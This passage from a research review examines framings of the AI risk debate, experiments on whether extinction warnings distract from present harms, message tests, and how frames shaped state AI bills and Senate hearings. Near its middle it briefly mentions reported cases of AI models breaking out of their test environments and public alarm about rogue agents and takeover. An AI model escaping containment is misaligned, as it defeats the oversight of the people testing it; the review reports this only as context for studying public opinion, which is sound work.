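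The left-wing groups want AI industry money to be a liability for any politician who accepts it, and they spent heavily on this in the 2026 elections. Also on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in October 2025 a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill that would let people sue AI companies over defective products. The two sides agree most on data centres, which local voters in both parties have tried to block.

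Populists and present-harms critics both blame concentrated power, but they speak for different people. DAIR puts marginalised communities first and worries about how researchers treat them. Populists speak for a majority, such as workers, parents or people who pay electricity bills, and need to win elections. Going by Ketelaars' findings about protesters, populists have the easier message because it concerns everyday life and blames specific companies.

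The diagnosis is less helpful for choosing a remedy. If the whole problem is who controls AI, a different owner should solve it, but populists disagree about whether that owner should be the state, workers or smaller American firms. MIRI would object that a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just as easily as a private one. Some populists seem to accept this. Steve Bannon, for example, signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would apply to public and private laboratories alike.

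### How researchers divide the field

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy, one text from each of three groups. They examine each text's vision of the future and its views on society, technology and how much people can change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Extinction unless governments intervene | Abundance through faster growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, or that they reject |
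| Who should lead | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | Affected communities |
| Technology | Progress that could escape human control | The source of material and moral progress | A field of political struggle |
| Room for human choice | A short time in which to stop | Prosperity follows if governments stay out | Inequality continues unless people organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the group's own solution. The comparison is clear, but it depends heavily on the choice of texts. MIRI and Andreessen wrote arguments about the future of AI, while DAIR wrote a guide to conducting research fairly, so DAIR naturally says less about legislation. The charge of fatalism also fits DAIR poorly, since Gebru complains that people wrongly think AI is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend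 "pragmatic" governance through pilot programmes, incident records and regular revision. This is close to the incrementalist frame, which they do not examine alongside the others. They also say they cannot tell how these ideas reach policymakers.

Gage sorts by organisation, using campaign finance records and news reports to track what each faction believes, who funds it and where it splits. The six factions are the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. This is the most practical scheme for someone following American politics, and it separates groups that a simpler scheme would merge. But its categories are of different kinds, since Gage defines AI Safety by its beliefs and the Pragmatists mainly by their work shaping the text of bills. Money is also much easier to trace than opinion, and three of the six factions had no political action committees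 in the 2026 elections.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the stereotypes of "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are misleading. The supposed split between them became prominent when ethics researchers attacked the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Both sides distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies, and many people combine views from both. They do find real differences. Ethics researchers mostly think an uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also tend to give priority to people who are already worse off, whereas safety researchers try to protect the greatest number, including future generations.

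The two sides also use the word "existential" differently. Safety researchers usually mean human extinction, but ethics researchers may mean a threat to the existence of one person or community. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* as an example, because it moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. The paper proposes keeping the term for extinction, which would reduce confusion but also give one side sole use of a powerful word.

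Bristow and colleagues drew largely on press articles, blogs and social media posts, where people are likely to sound angrier than they do at work. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every example. Their evidence is enough to show that the two stereotypes are inaccurate, but not how many people hold each combination of views.

### Whether the disagreement is moral

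In the September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied what AI optimists ("boomers") and pessimists ("doomers") disagree about. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and to label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises, separating root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

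The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good systems can contain bad ones, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there would be no chance to recover from the first catastrophic failure. The table gives the average share of each kind of disagreement in three debates.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
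|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. The figure for values in the relationships debate covers every disagreement, while the other figures cover only root disagreements. That debate is small, and values were not significantly more prominent in it than the speakers' premises would predict.

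The results suggest that better evidence could narrow the dispute about extinction, at least among observers. Moral appeals probably would not, since both sides already want humanity to survive. The method is limited because one host chose the guests and language models may miss values that speakers leave unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong did have the models infer missing premises, and found that 43 percent of value premises were implicit. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

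The finding should not be applied to present-harms critics, because the three debates leave out surveillance and discrimination, where the question is often whose interests should count. Even on jobs, two of the four root disagreements the study found between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average justifies urgent help for those it hurts. This fits Bristow and colleagues' view that ethics and safety researchers differ in their priorities as well as their forecasts.

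*Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans, starts without any camps. In the study, published in October 2026, they used a computer model to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three debates:

- whether developers should program AI with explicit rules or let it learn from data;
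- whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker;
- whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

Only the last of these resembles the dispute between accelerationists and people who fear losing control. DAIR blames companies, but the professionals interviewed most often blamed the data, and one insisted that "there's no such thing as bias in an AI". Another, whose view was closer to the critics', compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought India's cotton cheaply and sold it back as cloth.

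Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn events, and 77 percent were men. Their texts end in mid-2024, before populists made AI an election issue. They did not measure whether any frame changed how companies developed AI.

### What three camps are good for

Dividing the debate into accelerationist, risk-focused and incrementalist frames works well for one question, which is how early rules should apply to the most capable models. If a bill requires tests before release, readers can use the frames to predict fairly well who will call it premature, who will call it too weak and who will ask which agency should run the tests. The division also keeps the arguments separate enough to judge each on its merits.

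Dividing the debate into three camps works badly for the question of who should have power over AI. Andreessen, DAIR and the populists all say they fear that a few companies will dominate, but Andreessen wants fewer rules, DAIR wants communities to be able to say no, and the populists want to use elections to punish the companies. Residents voting on a data centre may care about their water and electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence.

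Simple labels can also make allies look as if they agree. A campaign finance tracker that Gage cites labels political groups "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". The second label covers both groups that Anthropic helped to fund and populists who want to make AI-industry money a political liability. They may well support the same bill, but an AI company's offer to help write it would reassure some and alarm the others.

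## Do warnings of catastrophe move the public or distract it?

Critics focused on AI's present harms say that warnings about extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. Some people who fear extinction worry instead that the warnings leave most of the public unmoved. Researchers have tested fairly directly whether the warnings make readers less concerned about problems like biased software or lost jobs. They know much less about whether the warnings make readers more willing to support regulation, or get them to sign a petition or contact a legislator.

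### The distraction argument

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that answers it, quotes its complaint about "fearmongering narratives". Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Warnings make people think more about extinction.
2. Attention is limited, so people then worry less about the harm AI causes now.
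3. When the public worries less about that harm, governments and companies do less about it.

Another version of the argument is about companies and politicians rather than public opinion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructs it from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by David Thorstad and remarks by Timnit Gebru. In this version, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, and technology executives come to dominate the policy debate. Companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for systems that do not exist yet. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, because a legislator who is as worried as ever about biased software could still spend the whole session on superintelligence.

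Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this version. They think ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than talk of extinction does. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to stop a system from escaping human control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause and a ban. The Newsom example is also limited, because a veto reflects one governor's priorities and doesn't show how much of the legislature's time the bill had already taken up.

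### What headlines about extinction did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first two steps of the public version. The two University of Zurich political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

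Some participants saw no headlines, while the others read five, each with a short opening text. The five were all about catastrophe, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

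The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some effects by luck.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
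|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
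| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The evidence supports the first step of the argument, though the effect was modest. The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, so if anything the headlines made people slightly more worried about present problems too. The exception came in May, when participants who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance, but it was the largest change on any of the ten-point scales, so it was worth checking. The larger June study found no sign of it. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than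 existential harm, whatever they had read.

Reading five headlines in one sitting differs from following years of news coverage. Participants could also raise their ratings for everything at once, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that the experiments count against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but leave open whether warnings affect funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. Hoes and Gilardi did not test legislators, funders or journalists, so the claim that warnings distract institutions is still untested.

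Polls fit the experiments' findings. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, the figure was 53 percent, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the warnings had crowded out everyday worries, the figure should have fallen further. This is weak evidence, because many other things happened in those six months.

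### Do warnings raise support for regulation?

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in their second study, but they don't report the results in the main text of their article. The nearest evidence comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

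The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary. Respondents compared pairs of possible AI regulations, each of which put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or the companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. By comparing many choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered by itself.

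Safety mattered most to respondents. They chose safety-first proposals roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals 44 percent, a 12-point gap that was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. The results favored safety in all seven countries, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

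Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This does not show that catastrophe headlines, which make people think AI is more dangerous, also raise support for strict rules. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, introducing each topic with a balanced account of its risks and benefits, and did not warn anyone about extinction. Also, someone who distrusts new technology in general might both see AI as risky and want strict rules, without either belief causing the other.

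Warnings may also do little to raise support for safety standards because most Americans already favor them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent disagreed. Warnings could therefore raise support by at most 14 points.

Warnings of catastrophe could still change which rules people want. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. So the milder policies proposed under the risk-focused frame already have majority support, while a halt does not. An experiment that gave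 warnings to a random subset of people and then offered everyone the same options would be more informative than another question about whether they favour regulation.

### Making people less afraid of a takeover

Advocates can also try to win support for regulation by moving attention away from catastrophe, which is roughly what the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises. The institute, an American think tank that helps nonprofits present social issues, wants people to see AI as a matter of social justice. It tested messages on 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024. All but about 400 took part in three survey experiments, run from July 2022 to March 2023, that compared people who had read a short message with people who had not.

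Some of the messages improved people's understanding of bias. When a message described AI as an "echo" of the biases in its data, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75 percent, which was not statistically significant. Agreement rose by 6.5 percent when the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Two explanations of how people are involved at every stage of AI development reduced the belief that AI does not need humans, by about 4 and 6 percent.

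None of the survey messages mentioned extinction. The evidence about existential fears comes mostly from focus groups with 36 people and from one-to-one interviews. Some participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. Reading that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are" seemed to reassure them, and they then talked more about how people could control it. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because, once those fears are "pushed to the background", people can focus on harms they can address.

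This is close to the reverse of the distraction argument. If the interviews are a good guide, advocates for present concerns can draw attention away from extinction risk, while Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of the opposite effect. But the comparison is shaky because a few dozen conversations are much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Reassuring people that AI is not conscious also fails to answer MIRI's argument about loss of control, which does not depend on consciousness. Someone who stops worrying after hearing that reassurance has learned nothing about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

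The FrameWorks Institute also asked people about policies, such as audits of training data and a right to sue AI companies. But the survey results it presents to support its recommendations are about what people understood, not which policies they backed. In interviews, though, messages about power led people to suggest remedies such as tighter regulation of the industry.

### Which messages people say would make them act

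In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They work in advocacy and communication at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They think AI could cause extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to fail. But they have a professional interest in showing that a better message can mobilise the public.

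An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme seemed to work regardless of wording.

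The ranking fits Ketelaars' finding that protesters respond to frames about everyday life. But Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their method allows when they call existential-risk messages "ineffective". The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last, and the order could have been the same whether all 18 messages moved people strongly or none did. Nobody in the study signed a petition or contacted a representative, and people are often poor judges of what would make them do so.

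Wording may also matter more than the averages suggest, because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero, the middle of the scale. A badly worded warning about extinction could have had a similar effect on its theme.

Even messages about jobs, the top theme, might not lead to much action. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. In frame analysis terms, a message about jobs can resonate as a diagnosis without giving people a reason to demand anything from the government.

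Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people resist warnings of extinction because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. All three psychological explanations are plausible, but the researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and which they credit with changing opinion and policy. They argue that it had this effect because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

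Their data on internet searches come closer to actual behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" as news spread about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as the researchers say, and looking something up takes little effort. Still, news of Raine's death seems to have interested people in regulation more than years of warnings about catastrophe.

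Trippenbach and colleagues propose to build on public anger about chatbots and children. That anger could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, and a government could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. This is frame bridging, because parents and people worried about extinction could support the same law. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the campaign might win only parental controls or age limits. Those would do little to help anyone control a superintelligence, and might satisfy the public enough to end the pressure for stronger rules.

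### Do the findings still hold?

All these experiments took place before the alarm of September 2026, and most took place when few people treated AI as a political priority. It remained a low priority until at least that summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues.

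A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and did rank AI as a top issue. They make up roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who ranked AI as a top issue. Believing the warning seems to have had almost no connection with making AI a priority. A campaign could therefore convince many more people that AI might kill everyone and still not change what they want politicians to work on.

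By the autumn, concern was higher. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the earlier polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 percent were concerned about loss of control, though the questions differed. Trippenbach and colleagues had described such concern as stagnating, but YouGov found that worry about AI ending the human race had grown since March 2025.

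These figures do not show that AI had become a priority, because it is easy to say "somewhat concerned" to a pollster who has just mentioned human survival. Only 38 percent were very concerned. When Quinnipiac University pollsters asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent said people using AI to do harm and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents.

The October poll from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC gives reason to doubt that jobs are a much better subject for campaigners than control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise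 keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China, so the accelerationists' main argument had less support than either.

These results differ from the message tests partly because people rated one goal at a time and could call both very important, while the message tests made them choose. "Human control" is also a gentler phrase than "extinction", and it may appeal both to someone who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis and to someone who fears a takeover. Campaigners might do better talking about control than about death, but nobody has shown this with a direct comparison.

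The low ranking of existential risk is probably the finding that is most out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people dismiss the danger because it is abstract and unprecedented. If they are right, OpenAI's accounts of models that broke out of their test environments should have made the danger easier to imagine. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk now ranks higher.

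The experiments on distraction may hold up better, but they could come out differently now. Many people in a control group today would already have heard the warnings, so reading five more headlines would probably have less effect than it did in 2024. Heavy coverage could also distract in a way that a short experiment cannot detect, if reporters who used to cover biased software spent months on rogue agents instead. Researchers would have to study newsrooms and committee schedules to find that effect.

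Partisanship could also change how people respond. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to preferences about regulation across their seven countries combined, but that pooled result could hide a divide within any one of them. In the United States, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals after 2023 but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. If people have begun to treat the warnings as one party's message, the same headline could now persuade a liberal and put off a conservative, and an average effect from 2024 would be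 a poor guide to how either responds.

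## Do frames change what legislators do?

Voters can worry about AI for years without their representatives doing anything about it. A frame could influence legislators directly by drawing their attention to AI, changing what they require in a bill, or changing how they vote. Most of the evidence is about attention, which is the easiest of these to measure.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

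In late 2021 two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, ran an experiment on American state legislatures. Working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. Each office received one of six versions at random. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had an economic version, which stressed technological competition, and an ethical version. The economic story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

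In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. They report that, compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so if 5 in every 100 offices responded to the control emails, for example, between 6 and 7 would respond to a story.

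Offices responded to the ethical emails as much as to the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff say this held in both parties. The result surprised them because policymakers so often discuss AI in terms of innovation. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws responded more to stories. That fits the argument that stories matter most while policymakers know little about a technology, but those offices also responded more to expert information.

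A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to know more. An opponent of regulation might read about Williams to prepare a rebuttal. Stories can even reduce support for a cause, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, a study of messages to state legislators about childcare policy. The AI experiment also compared only economic and ethical framing, so we don't know how legislators would have responded to a warning about human extinction.

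### Does Congress follow the public?

Legislators also hear about AI from the public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. It used keywords to identify tweets about innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

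The table shows how much Congress's tweets changed when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied.

| Subject | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Increase over the weekly average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

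The public led Congress on only one of the three frames, innovation, which covers the economic side of AI. Congress had very little effect on the public. Schiff found much the same pattern with a second model, which tested whether the public's tweets predicted Congress's tweets over the following two weeks.

The result for ethics is less clear than it looks because members of Congress tweeted about AI ethics only about twice a week. With so few tweets, even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect, and the difference between 13 and 20 percent may be due to chance. But the public was probably not the main reason Congress became interested in ethics. Over the three years, the subject grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but never exceeded about 8 percent of the public's.

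Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, since a news event could make both groups tweet more. People who used the hashtag in 2017 were also probably more interested in technology than the average voter, and legislators don't listen to all voters equally. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of New York University research not specifically about AI, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have more influence.

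### How Idaho's bill lost its bias requirement

The best evidence that arguments can change a bill comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. They followed AI bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings, amendments and votes between 2019 and 2022.

Idaho's HB 118 (2019), sponsored by Representative Chaney, a Republican, dealt with pretrial risk assessment, in which software helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original bill would have required evidence that these tools were free of bias. It would also have opened them to public inspection, even if their makers claimed the details were trade secrets.

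At the committee hearing, supporters of the bill argued that the software could bring racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that there was no such bias. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, called the bias "a theoretical potential problem". He was more worried about the existing bail system, which he considered financially unfair. The software might help replace that system, and he thought the bill would prevent this.

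Chaney and his allies then changed their main argument. Chaney said the chief concern was that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. This argument did not require Hartgen to accept that the software was biased, because someone who thought the tools were fair could still want to see how they worked.

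The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney offered to amend it to focus on transparency, and legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. Both Republican-dominated chambers then passed it unanimously. It became the first state law to regulate AI in pretrial risk assessment.

The order of events supports the view that the argument affected the wording. Supporters began to stress transparency at the hearing, before the amendment, so they did not invent the argument afterwards to justify it. But Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note that people doubted whether anyone could validate a tool as free of bias. That practical objection might have led legislators to remove the requirement even if nobody had changed how they talked about the bill.

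The unanimous vote is harder to attribute to the frame, because the final bill required less than the original. Legislators who opposed the first version may have accepted the remaining requirement without being persuaded by the new argument.

Money is another explanation. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a reason to obstruct the software. Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill. Transparency may have been the best public argument for a law that the industry wanted for other reasons. Republicans could support business and regulation at once, which is usually harder when the industry lobbying is the one being regulated.

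### Subsystem shopping

Chaney also tried to broaden the debate beyond criminal justice. He said the culture had become desensitised to technology and asked what people would come to accept. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit against Idaho over its use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, this testimony interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. The testimony framed HB 118 as a rule about how government uses software, a subject on which the parties had no settled positions.

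They call this strategy "subsystem shopping", which means placing an issue in the policy area where it meets the least conflict. It differs from the more familiar "venue shopping", in which campaigners choose a favourable institution, such as a court when the legislature is hostile. A subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature and argue that a bill about police software is really about privacy, schools or government technology. AI suits the strategy because it can plausibly belong to many policy areas.

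The cases cover five laws, two of them in Illinois.

| Law | Main problem in the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: pretrial software | Bias, then transparency | Open the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Tell applicants about the AI and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: choosing whom to interview | Racial bias | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
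| Colorado, 2021: insurance | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including racial discrimination | Pause new purchases by police and public schools | Bipartisan |

In Illinois, as in Idaho, the transparency bill had broad support. Republican opposition appeared two years later, when legislators turned to racial bias and wanted data from employers. Because the requirement had changed along with the argument, the new frame may not explain the opposition. Some opponents said that reporting would burden small businesses, an objection they could have made whatever the reason for the rule.

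Colorado's 2021 insurance law looks like the clearest case of a frame dividing the parties. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much racial discrimination there was in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should deal with it. Each of these disagreements matched an older one between the parties. The bill passed on a party-line vote over Republican opposition.

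The witnesses also split in a familiar way, with ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposing the bill or asking for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supporting it. No academics testified.

A year later Colorado passed the facial recognition law with Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The new law was arguably stricter, since it temporarily stopped agencies from buying the technology. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and Colorado's police chiefs also wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software.

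Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff think it helped that the bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators did not see it purely as a fight about crime. That is plausible, but the difference in business opposition seems to me a simpler explanation. In 2021 an established industry was fighting rules on its own pricing, while in 2022 a young company with little lobbying experience was fighting rules on government agencies, and some of those agencies' representatives wanted limits. Legislators discussed racial discrimination in both years, so the subject did not by itself drive all Republicans away.

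The evidence for deliberate shopping is also indirect. Testimony and votes can show what sponsors argued, but not why they chose that argument. Colorado's sponsors might have included schools only because they were worried about cameras there.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied only bills that became law, partly because those leave fuller records, so they could not tell whether a divisive frame had killed any bills or explain why some AI bills pass and others fail. Talking about discrimination may have lost Colorado's sponsors Republican votes, but they had enough Democrats to pass the insurance bill anyway. A sponsor with a secure majority has less reason to look for a frame that both parties like.

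### What 129 legislators said

Alongside the cases, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators from December 2021 to early 2022. They emailed 7,355 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

The answers suggest broad agreement that AI was a problem. Most respondents in both parties (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65 percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating now. The parties differed more over the remedy. Two thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter government oversight. The parties in Illinois similarly agreed on notice and consent but began to divide over reporting.

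They also differed over some uses of AI. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the shares were nearly equal, at 28 and 31 percent. These results fit the idea that legislators judge AI according to the policy area it appears in.

With so few responses, the survey is better at finding large disagreements than at confirming agreement. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily miss a 15-point gap between the parties. The legislators who answered an email about AI policy were probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored it. They also answered before ChatGPT's release, when few companies or party leaders had given them a position to follow.

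### Shared language in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release. Twenty-one witnesses, many of whom worked for technology companies, testified over 15 hours. The paper identifies three beliefs that senators and industry witnesses shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

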